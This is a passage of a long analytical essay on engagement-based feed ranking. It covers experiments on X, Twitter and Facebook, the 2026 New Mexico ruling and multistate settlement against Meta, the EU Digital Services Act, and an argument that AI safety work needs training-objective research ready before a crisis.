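| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who began on the chronological feed, 40.9% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Facebook experiment.

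The accounts people followed help explain the difference, because someone who turns the algorithm off still sees posts from accounts it led them to follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed posts from political activists more often and posts from news organizations less than half as often. Among participants who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The new follows also affected the chronological feeds of those who switched, which contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

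The X results are a good reason to be cautious about the Facebook null results, but they do not overturn them. X in 2023 had a different owner, a different algorithm and more politics in its feed. The effects also came mainly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ in personality from those who kept the default, and the researchers could not rule out that this explains part of the effects.

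Even when the algorithm changed people's opinions, it did not make them more hostile to the other party. The experiment is therefore evidence that ranking can influence politics, but it doesn't support the common claim that engagement ranking makes people hate each other.

### Asking users what they want to see

Platforms can rank posts by stated preferences, meaning what people say they want to see, instead of by engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two methods on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025).

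In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. The participants then judged these posts in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

The posts that Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological list (0.47 SD), more hostility to the writer's political opponents (0.24 SD), and stronger partisanship (0.24 SD). Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Participants said the algorithm's political posts made them feel 0.17 SD worse about their own political opponents.

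Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall than those in the chronological list (0.06 SD), but they liked its political choices less (−0.18 SD). The political result counts against the defence that an engagement algorithm merely gives people what they want.

The researchers built a third list from the same posts. They gave a post 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the ten highest-scoring posts. These posts were happier, less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's algorithm had chosen.

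The stated-preference list reduced hostility mostly by removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Suppose a Democrat wants to see a joke at Republicans' expense but doesn't want to see a polite post by a Republican senator. A feed based on both preferences will upset her less, but it will also give her a narrower view of politics. Compared with the engagement list, the stated-preference list did not significantly change how people felt about either side.

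Milli and colleagues reduced hostile posts with a small change to how they broke ties. When several posts had the same score, they put those without hostility to the other side first instead of choosing at random. This did not give readers more posts from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person, half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement algorithm. A platform that could choose from thousands might find more civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to see.

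These results seem to conflict with those of the 2020 experiments because the researchers asked different questions. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt right after reading each post, while Guess and colleagues asked about their general attitudes weeks or months into the treatment. A post can briefly irritate someone without changing their opinion of the other political side.

### Moving hostile political posts down the feed

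A more direct approach is to identify posts that might make people hostile and show fewer of them. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) proposed turning measures from social science into quantities that a feed could maximize or minimize. The software estimates how much a post expresses attitudes that researchers have linked to damage to democracy, instead of how likely someone is to click on it.

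Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered people's real X feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2025. Their browser extension intercepted a person's feed, sent it to a server and returned it in a new order, which caused a delay of about three seconds when the person first opened the feed.

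A large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for violence by one's own side and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The software classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start of the study.

The experiment took place in the summer of 2024 and lasted ten days, with three days of normal use followed by seven of treatment. In one trial, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched each treated person's politics. Control groups in both trials saw unaltered feeds.

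Participants rated the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) before and after the treatment. Seeing fewer hostile posts made their ratings 2.11 points warmer than the control group's, and seeing more made them 2.48 points colder. Participants with the reduced feed also reported less anger (by about 5 points out of 100) and sadness (by about 4) while using it, but these differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

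Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it does not mean that a week with a new feed reverses those three years. The researchers measured the effect a day after the treatment ended, and it may have faded afterward. The first result was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The second trial found the opposite result, which makes it more believable that the posts themselves were responsible.

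The gap between this result and the Facebook studies is smaller than it looks. If people's answers on the 100-degree scale have a standard deviation (SD) of about 20 degrees, an effect of two degrees is 0.1 SD. Nyhan and colleagues said they could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more. An effect of about 0.1 SD would fall just below that limit, although most of their estimates were much closer to zero. Piccardi's treatment also targeted hostility more precisely. Facebook demoted all posts from like-minded sources, including family news, while Piccardi's software cut people's exposure to hostile political posts by 91%.

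The experiment found no significant change in time spent, posts, likes or reshares. That is encouraging for a company worried about losing users, but a sample of 727 people is too small to rule out a small drop in use. Daily sessions were 1.49 in the treatment group and 1.53 in the control group, a difference of about 3% that could easily be chance. A real fall of that size would have worried managers at Facebook, which ran its own ranking tests on far more people.

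This treatment demoted some posts, while X's engagement algorithm still chose the posts and ordered most of them. The result shows that a platform can reduce hostility, at least briefly, without abandoning engagement as its main objective. But the treatment demoted a large amount of legal speech that broke no rule, the kind of measure Facebook's executives had found hardest to accept.

### Approval across political divides, and ratings of quality

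Bridging applies the principle behind Community Notes to a whole feed, so an attack popular with one party would no longer rank above a post that both parties found worthwhile.

Suppose a platform shows two posts to equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users. The first mocks a Republican politician, and 60% of the left and 2% of the right like it. The second explains how to apply for help after a flood, and 30% of the left and 25% of the right like it. The first gets more likes overall, 31% against 27.5%. If the platform instead scores each post by the share of likes from the group that liked it less, the flood post ranks higher, with 25% against 2%.

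Such a rule could also rank a true report of wrongdoing by one party below a pleasant post about dogs, because the report may get little approval from that party's supporters. Platforms therefore have to decide how far to lower a post's ranking for being divisive.

The broadest test of such ideas is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). Its organizers held a peer-reviewed competition to find new ranking algorithms, then compared five alternatives, including bridging methods, with the platforms' own rankings. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to one of the five or a control group. A browser extension applied the new rankings on three platforms at once for six months around the 2024 US presidential election.

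The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reported that the new rankings had lowered its preregistered main outcome index, and concluded that platforms could reduce polarization without losing engagement. This is important evidence against the idea that a company must choose between a less divisive feed and an active one. The experiment lasted far longer than Piccardi's and used several algorithms, so its results depend less on the merits of one classifier or on a single unusual week.

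The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used the phone apps still saw ordinary feeds there. This may have made the effects smaller than they would be if a platform adopted the new rankings itself. The engagement result is also limited because the team, working from outside the platforms, could not track advertising revenue or test whether users would stay for years.

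Platforms can also optimize for quality ratings, which YouTube and Facebook have both used for some content. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) tested this on a smaller scale, in news comment sections. The researchers trained software to recognize constructive comments, curious ones and personal stories, and used its scores to reorder the discussions. Ranking by constructiveness and curiosity made the comments seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting to readers. This shows that people notice a better order, but it is weak evidence of any effect on how they vote or treat their opponents.

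Bagchi and colleagues analyzed Facebook data that come closer to a full-scale test of quality ratings, but the data cannot separate the effect of the quality scores from that of the other emergency measures.

### A simulation in which the alternatives helped little

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) gave a more pessimistic answer in *Can We Fix Social Media?*. They built a small artificial platform with 500 users played by a language model, with profiles based on American survey data. The users could post, repost and follow each other.

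The platform had no complex engagement algorithm, yet it developed three familiar problems. Users mostly followed people on their own side, a few accounts received most of the attention, and accounts that were more partisan gained more followers and reposts. The researchers then tried six changes, including a chronological feed, a bridging algorithm, more posts from the other party, and hidden like and follower counts.

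The improvements were modest, and some changes made another problem worse. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but made extreme posts more prominent. Bridging weakened the link between partisanship and attention but concentrated attention on fewer accounts. Larooij and Törnberg traced these problems to how networks grow. People repost what provokes them, their followers see it and follow the author, and the author's next post reaches a larger audience.

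If that explanation is right, critics have blamed the ranking formula too much, because resharing and following would produce much of the same result without it. The finding from X fits part of this explanation, since a brief period with an algorithm made lasting changes to whom people followed.

But a language model may exaggerate how partisans behave, and its simulated users have no jobs, families or interests besides politics. Piccardi's experiment and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested real people, so their results are stronger evidence of whether a new ranking can reduce hostility in the short term. The simulation's main advantage is that everyone on the platform got the new ranking at once, and their networks could change in response.

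### What would change if everyone had the new feed

Almost everyone on Facebook kept the old ranking during the 2020 experiments. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States at the time, and about half of the 23,377 people in the like-minded study received the altered feed, or roughly one American user in 20,000. A newspaper that wrote angry headlines to win comments would not have noticed losing those readers, so it had no reason to change them.

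Changing the ranking for every user could also change what people post. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that they had become more negative after it adopted its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric in 2018, which suggests that this effect could be large. Participants in the 2020 experiments, however, still saw posts written for an engagement-based feed, even when their own feed was chronological. Milli and colleagues make the same point about Twitter, and say the long-term effect of engagement ranking could be greater than the difference they measured.

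When researchers change one feed at a time, they also miss what happens when a whole group of friends sees something else. If one person's feed stops showing hostile posts, her friends still see them and can repeat them at dinner or send them to her in private messages.

The experiments also provide little evidence about rare but serious harms. They measured average attitudes among American volunteers, most of whom would never attack anyone. A ranking that helped a few hundred people organize a riot, or spread incitement in a country with little moderation, might not change a survey average. The US results are therefore a poor guide to what a different feed would have done in Myanmar in 2017.

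A platform could answer some of these questions by changing the ranking for whole cities or countries, in random order, and tracking both what publishers wrote and what users saw. Facebook was already varying its ranking by country in 2018, when it relied less on meaningful social interactions (MSI) in some places, so this kind of test was technically possible. Researchers with a browser extension cannot run it, because the extension changes only what their volunteers see and leaves everyone else's incentives to post the same.

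The effects these experiments missed could favour either side of the argument. If publishers had an incentive to win approval from both parties, they might report more carefully, and the benefits would exceed those the experiments measured. They might also learn to produce bland posts that nobody dislikes, or to imitate whatever the quality software rewards. A new objective that works for six months on material written for the old one has not yet been tested against people trying to exploit it.

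## 2026: courts and regulators turn to product design

Only the companies, or a court, legislature or regulator, could change the ranking for every user at once. In March 2026 two American juries found against Meta in cases about harm to young people. In August a judge ruled that its platforms were a public nuisance, and most states settled with the company for up to about $17 billion. The cases concerned teenagers' mental health and sexual exploitation rather than elections or false stories, but they bear on ranking because the lawyers suing Meta blamed much of the harm on software that maximizes engagement.

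### From users' posts to the company's product

Under Section 230, a court may not treat a website as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts there. This usually prevented people from suing a platform for carrying a harmful post or failing to remove it.

Lawyers avoided Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, by suing over product design. They argued that a platform, like a carmaker, must provide a reasonably safe design, whatever its users post. An early success came in 2021, when a federal appeals court ruled in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Parents alleged that a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast before a fatal crash. The court let the suit proceed because the claim concerned a filter Snap had built, not anyone's post.

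Critics see the focus on product design as a way to evade the law. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment had long blocked high-profile suits by state attorneys general, who could now bring them by persuading courts that the suits targeted product design.

That objection is weak for a speed filter. It is also weak for a notification at two in the morning, which can wake a child whatever it links to. It is stronger for a feed, because people keep scrolling to see the posts, and the ranking system chooses which posts they see. The closer a feature is to that choice, the harder it is to separate the design from the content.

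The First Amendment's protection of speech makes ranking even harder to regulate. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a feed that a platform compiles under its own content standards as the platform's expression. The Court left open whether the First Amendment also protects a feed that responds only to how users behave. Ranking by predicted engagement looks much like the second kind, but the major platforms also apply demotions and quality scores, so their feeds combine both kinds.

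The same year, a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when its algorithm promoted a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old, because the recommendation was TikTok's own expressive activity. The ruling helps plaintiffs overcome a Section 230 defense, but if recommendations are a company's own speech, the company can also claim First Amendment protection for them.

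### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Instagram and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that had harmed a young California woman's mental health. It awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The companies have contested the verdict, so an appeals court could still reject the legal theory behind it.

The sum was tiny for either company. The case mattered because it showed that a jury would accept the argument about design, and many other people had brought similar claims. But the jury was deciding whether the companies had injured one person and what they owed her, and it could not tell them how to rank posts.

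### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms. The court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. In a separate suit, filed by the state in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October 2026 to pay $25 billion.

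The first trial was about what Meta had told the public. On 24 March 2026, the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The penalty was $375 million, based on the maximum of $5,000 for each violation.

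Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court heard the second part of the case without a jury in May. In his 6 August ruling, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he concluded that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public. Earlier public nuisance cases in the state had involved a smoky junkyard and contaminated groundwater.

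Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory to argue that a court may order the owner to stop the pollution but not to close the factory. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and ads as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution. He wrote that the platforms are a nuisance because their "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers and burden schools, hospitals and the police.

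### What the evidence showed about ranking

Much of the evidence came from inside Meta. A 2018 report described autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". A 2022 presentation estimated that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. A 2023 presentation stated that "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms."

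Narayanan, the computer scientist who published an account of recommendation algorithms in 2023, testified for the state. He told the court that Meta could optimize for educational goals, give safety and well-being more weight, ask users more often what they valued, or measure value over longer periods. Biedscheid accepted that maximizing engagement and time spent was "not the only way such algorithms can be designed".

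The evidence on mental health was broader and less conclusive. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, controlling for other factors the survey measured. He estimated that 21% of those aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Meta's experts replied that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought their test was too restrictive and preferred to consider all the evidence together, including studies that followed teenagers over time.

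Ward's figure is weaker evidence about the effects of ranking than about social media overall. It comes from a survey taken at one time, and some teenagers may use social media more because they are unhappy. The estimate also covers every platform, and Biedscheid acknowledged that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram. It cannot show how many of these teenagers would have been better off if Instagram had ranked content differently. The legal test did not require that number, since Meta only had to be a substantial contributor to the harm.

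The link between recommendations and sexual exploitation was more direct. In a 2019 internal document, Meta reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who gain children's trust in order to abuse them) were teenagers. In 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke the rules. Software that predicts which accounts a person will engage with can learn from a predator's activity as it does from any other user's.

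### What the judge ordered

The state wanted $3.7 billion to repair the damage, according to *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026). Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. He allowed for five years of spending instead of the fifteen the state's expert proposed, refused to make Meta pay for new clinics, and reduced the total because other companies shared the blame.

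He also ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- Meta must limit them to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined.
- It must stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, except for messages from people they are connected to and urgent alerts.
- It must hide the number of likes on posts unless a parent agrees to show them.
- It may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no existing connection with that minor.
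- It must prevent minors from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its AI chatbots. Adults may not use the chatbots to simulate such conversations with a minor.

Biedscheid noted that Meta had spent much of the case explaining how teenagers get round its safety tools, but had then expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended. He found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

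The monthly limit of 90 hours, or about three hours a day, will affect only the heaviest users. Meta's data showed that the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day on it. At that rate, a teenager would reach the limit on the nineteenth day of the month.

The ban on recommending minors to adults is the only one of these measures that directly restricts recommendations. It removes minors' accounts from the pool of possible recommendations to adults before the software scores any of them. That could prevent much of the harm described in Meta's own documents, and it does not depend on recognizing which adults are predators. But the software can still rank the remaining accounts by predicted engagement.

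### Why he left the algorithms alone

Biedscheid treated liability and remedy differently. On liability, he reasoned that Section 230 did not apply because the state was suing over the effects of Meta's features, not over users' posts. He relied on *Lemmon*, *Anderson* and a 2025 Nevada Supreme Court decision that let a suit over TikTok's design go ahead.

In deciding the remedy, he sorted the features by how closely they were tied to content. He thought he could restrict notifications, which often arrive when a person isn't using the app, and like counts, which can be removed without changing the post. Autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations determine how users encounter other people's posts, so an order to change them risked violating Section 230 and the First Amendment.

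Biedscheid also worried that changing these features on Instagram alone might drive teenagers to TikTok and damage Meta without protecting anyone. Meta's rivals use the same features, but only Meta was before the court. He wrote that rules for the whole industry should come from legislators or the executive branch.

Biedscheid also called the state's requests about the algorithm "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and compared them to putting the factory in receivership. He granted "no abatement relief" on the design of Meta's algorithms and refused to appoint a child safety monitor for similar reasons. For the features he left alone, he relied on warnings and education, including a weekly on-screen banner for minors with links to safety information.

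Biedscheid found that optimizing for engagement made the platforms a nuisance, but he did not order Meta to stop. This result is odd but legally coherent, since a court can make a company pay for harm without having the power to dictate how it presents speech. The state could have answered his complaint about vagueness by requesting something narrower that an auditor could check, such as a ban on using predicted time spent to rank posts for minors. That request would still have faced the constitutional objection and the concern about competition.

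Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms* suggested that the ruling's restraint might please people who had feared the case would undermine Section 230. But KANW (2026) reported that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, listed Section 230 among several antiquated laws. Meta said it would appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*, and an appeal could delay the payment. The order covers only users in New Mexico, and a former federal prosecutor said in PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Congress needed to set a uniform rule.

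Legislators may be able to go further than Biedscheid did. A California law passed in 2024, SB 976, restricts personalized feeds for minors unless a parent consents. An industry group challenged it, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the feed restrictions as a whole but blocked a rule on hiding like counts. Biedscheid had taken nearly the opposite view of which feature was safer to regulate. Meta then filed its own suit against California, arguing that the restrictions on personalized feeds violated its First Amendment rights (Meta, 2025). Judges disagree about which design features the government can regulate, and no final ruling has established that the Constitution protects ranking by predicted engagement.

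### The settlement with 47 states

On 18 August, four other states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. A week later, their lawyers showed an Instagram design director a 2023 presentation he had co-written about responding to regulation. One slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He said he didn't remember writing it, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026), and Meta settled the next morning.

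The agreement covered 52 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day for the 27 states with claims in the federal case. The other states needed their own judgments before they could be paid, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. New Mexico did not join. Texas made a separate agreement, and AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) put the possible total, including Texas, at about $18 billion.

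The settlement went further than Biedscheid's order in several respects:

| Measure for users under 18 | New Mexico order | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day, unless a parent allows more |
| Use at night | No limit | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent allows it |
| Notifications | None at night or in school hours, with exceptions | None at night or in school hours by default |
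| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Feed without personalization | No requirement | Available as an option |
| Outside oversight | No monitor | Independent auditor |

Meta must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's Office.

A settlement can include measures that a court might have been unable to order. In November 2023, in related suits by families and school districts, Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred claims over algorithms that promote addictive use and claims that platforms should have had default time limits and night-time blocks. In 2026 Meta agreed to the time limits and the night block, but on algorithms it agreed only to offer an alternative.

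### Money that depends on YouTube and TikTok

Meta must pay about $12 billion whatever its rivals do. Another $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar restrictions and making comparable payments.

*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta will also tighten its limits if its rivals, including Snap, are bound by equivalent rules. The night block would then run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. California's attorney general describes the new time limit as one hour a day, but the settlement sets it at 60 minutes for each app, so a teenager could still spend two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined.

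Meta has a competitive reason to offer to pay more if its rivals accept the same rules. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, and Meta loses that time to a rival. If every large platform has the same limit, each risks losing less of its users' time by obeying it. The arrangement addresses the competitive problem that had worried Biedscheid, but it depends on companies that were not parties to the agreement.

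### Did the settlement change the ranking?

Supporters see the settlement as changing the product itself, not just its moderation. Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, called the changes "more comprehensive than any court has ordered so far" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) and expected them to become a template for the industry. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) pointed out that the limits are legally binding and no longer a matter of company policy. By contrast, Facebook could withdraw its emergency measures of 2020 whenever it chose.

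Supporters are also right that these fixes differ from moderation. A night block works without anyone identifying harmful posts, and it protects a teenager's sleep whatever the feed contains. Mick Tobin, of the Young People's Alliance, told Bansal and Hendrix that the measures were "the design protections young people have demanded for years".

The settlement's main requirement for recommendations is that Meta offer a choice. Meta must give teenagers the option of a chronological feed that isn't personalized and show them prompts about turning off autoplay and personalization, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta*. Parents can make the chronological feed the default for their children, as the privacy group EPIC notes. The personalized feed remains the default for everyone else, and the settlement sets no new target for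 it to maximize.

Critics focus on that default. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law group told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal overemphasized parental controls and did not confront "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving". Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said it also left infinite scroll in place.

Meta found internally that 1.1% of teenagers used an optional time limit, which suggests that few will change a default. Prompts and parents may persuade more of them to try the chronological feed, but Meta would need to make it the default to reach most teenagers. The states changed the default for time limits, which now apply unless a parent intervenes.

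Even teenagers who switch to a chronological feed may not get a better one. The switch removes Meta's demotions along with its engagement predictions, and in the 2020 experiment, Facebook users with a chronological feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources.

The time limit may affect ranking indirectly. Once a teenager has used up two hours, Meta gains nothing from making the next post harder to resist, so it has less reason to develop features that lengthen teenagers' visits. But it can still gain by persuading a teenager who spends 40 minutes a day to spend 80. And when the limit cuts a teenager's use from five hours a day to two, the software can choose the posts in those two hours exactly as before.

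### Finding the teenagers and checking the results

The new limits apply to people whose actual or predicted age is 13 to 17, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Their effectiveness therefore depends on how well Meta can identify teenagers. Meta will use a classifier to do this, much as platforms use classifiers to choose which posts to demote.

According to EFF (2026), a digital rights group, if Meta uses its own methods to determine age, the agreement allows it after two years to mistake up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 5% of those aged 13 to 15 for adults. These teenagers could miss the protections, in addition to any who deliberately deceive the system. EFF objects that the agreement sets no limit on how many adults Meta may mistake for children. Those adults would have to appeal.

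Meta and a committee of attorneys general will choose an independent auditor, who will have access to staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. This is a much stronger check than the figures Meta chooses to publish. In New Mexico, Biedscheid had found Meta's reports on prevalence insufficient to inform users of the risks, after an expert testified that the reports reflected the company's ability to detect problems.

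Jeff Allen, who wrote Facebook's 2019 report on troll farms and later co-founded the Integrity Institute, welcomed the audits but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the results confidential, so outsiders may never learn whether the limits improved teenagers' sleep or mood. An auditor who checks compliance with time limits also has no reason to test whether a different ranking would have helped more.

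### Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union can require changes to recommendation systems more directly than an American court can. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied since August 2023 to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission enforces the DSA against these platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

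The DSA requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, how their services contribute to "systemic risks", including harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors and people's mental well-being. They must consider the design of their recommendation systems and then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The law lists adapting those systems as one such step. Independent auditors check compliance every year.

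A platform's safety work must therefore cover its ranking objective. But the platform writes the first assessment itself, and the law doesn't specify what a feed should maximize. The platform may conclude that moderators and labels are enough, unless the Commission can show otherwise.

The law specifically requires each of the largest platforms to offer at least one version of its recommendations that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. This resembles the option in the American settlement, but it covers adults too.

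A Dutch case showed how a company can weaken such an option through design. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they closed the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to remember what users chose. Meta could still rank the default feed by engagement after the ruling.

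The Commission has also brought cases against addictive design. The quickest to be resolved involved TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU. The commitment removed one incentive to keep watching but did not change the app's recommendations.

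In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations broke the law. It considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and said the company should change the basic design of the service, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommendation system. TikTok rejected the findings. At this preliminary stage a company can see the evidence and reply, and it faces no penalty or obligation to change anything.

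The Commission had opened similar proceedings against Meta in May 2024 because Facebook and Instagram may encourage addictive behaviour in children and draw them into "rabbit holes" of similar content. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the company's switch to Grok-based recommendations.

The Commission's demand that TikTok adapt its recommendation system comes closest to addressing the ranking objective, of all the measures courts and regulators pursued. TikTok might satisfy it by replacing predicted watch time with viewers' own ratings, which would change the objective itself. It might also keep the same objective and insert an unrelated video after every ten on one subject. Unless the Commission specifies what the system may maximize, or tests what users see afterwards, TikTok could comply either way.

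## The argument from social media to AI

The history of social media after 2016 suggests that AI developers will respond to a crisis by buying filters, and will go on training their models much as before. It also suggests a remedy. The full argument has five steps:

1. A crisis brings a company's safety staff money and attention, but only for a short time.
2. The company spends the money on fixes that are ready, quick to install, visible to outsiders and cheap to the product, meaning that customers hardly notice them.
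3. Filters and human reviewers meet these conditions. A new training objective usually doesn't, because researchers must first develop and test it, outsiders can hardly see it, and it may make the product less popular.
4. A crisis in AI will therefore pay mainly for filters.
5. Anyone who wants a different outcome should develop and test better training methods before the crisis.

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, then fine-tune it, partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or software score them, and the training adjusts the model towards answers that score higher. This score has the same role as the weighted sum in a feed, so changing what earns a high score is an objective-level change. A filter is separate software that checks a user's request or the model's answer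 and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Training a model to refuse one kind of request falls between an objective-level change and a filter, much like a demotion, because it changes the scores only for cases the developer has thought of.

The remedy a company chooses depends on what it can finish while attention lasts. Suppose attention lasts six months after an incident. A filter takes one month to build. A new training method takes twelve months of research and three of testing, so it would be ready nine months too late. If researchers had finished the twelve months of work before the incident, the company could complete testing with three months to spare.

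### Where the parts of the argument come from

The idea of a short opening comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book described three separate "streams" in policymaking: problems, policies and politics. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, the streams occasionally meet in a policy window, an often brief opportunity to join them. Specialists refine proposals slowly, while a disaster can make a problem urgent overnight, so the proposal that is adopted often predates the crisis.

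*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on AI policy, gives three American examples of proposals that predated a crisis and shaped the law passed after it. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue within days, with terms based largely on a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations a commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. After the attacks of September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the Patriot Act. The examples show that a ready proposal can become law, but they leave out ready proposals that failed. In all three cases, the proposals also advanced through relationships inside government, which outside researchers may not have.

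Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the research institute Chatham House. They studied the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones. They want governments to draft treaties in advance and to have tools ready for shutting down or patching a dangerous model.

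The part about objectives comes from work on recommendation software. Vendrov and Nixon (2019), in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, treated feeds as a case of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. They argued that companies had invested too little in feeds that served users better, even if such feeds were valuable, because the research was difficult and its benefits would go partly to others. They expected companies to adopt better methods once someone had shown them to be practical and profitable. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 researchers, working for three to five years, could bring that point three years closer. They also estimated a 30% chance, roughly, that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

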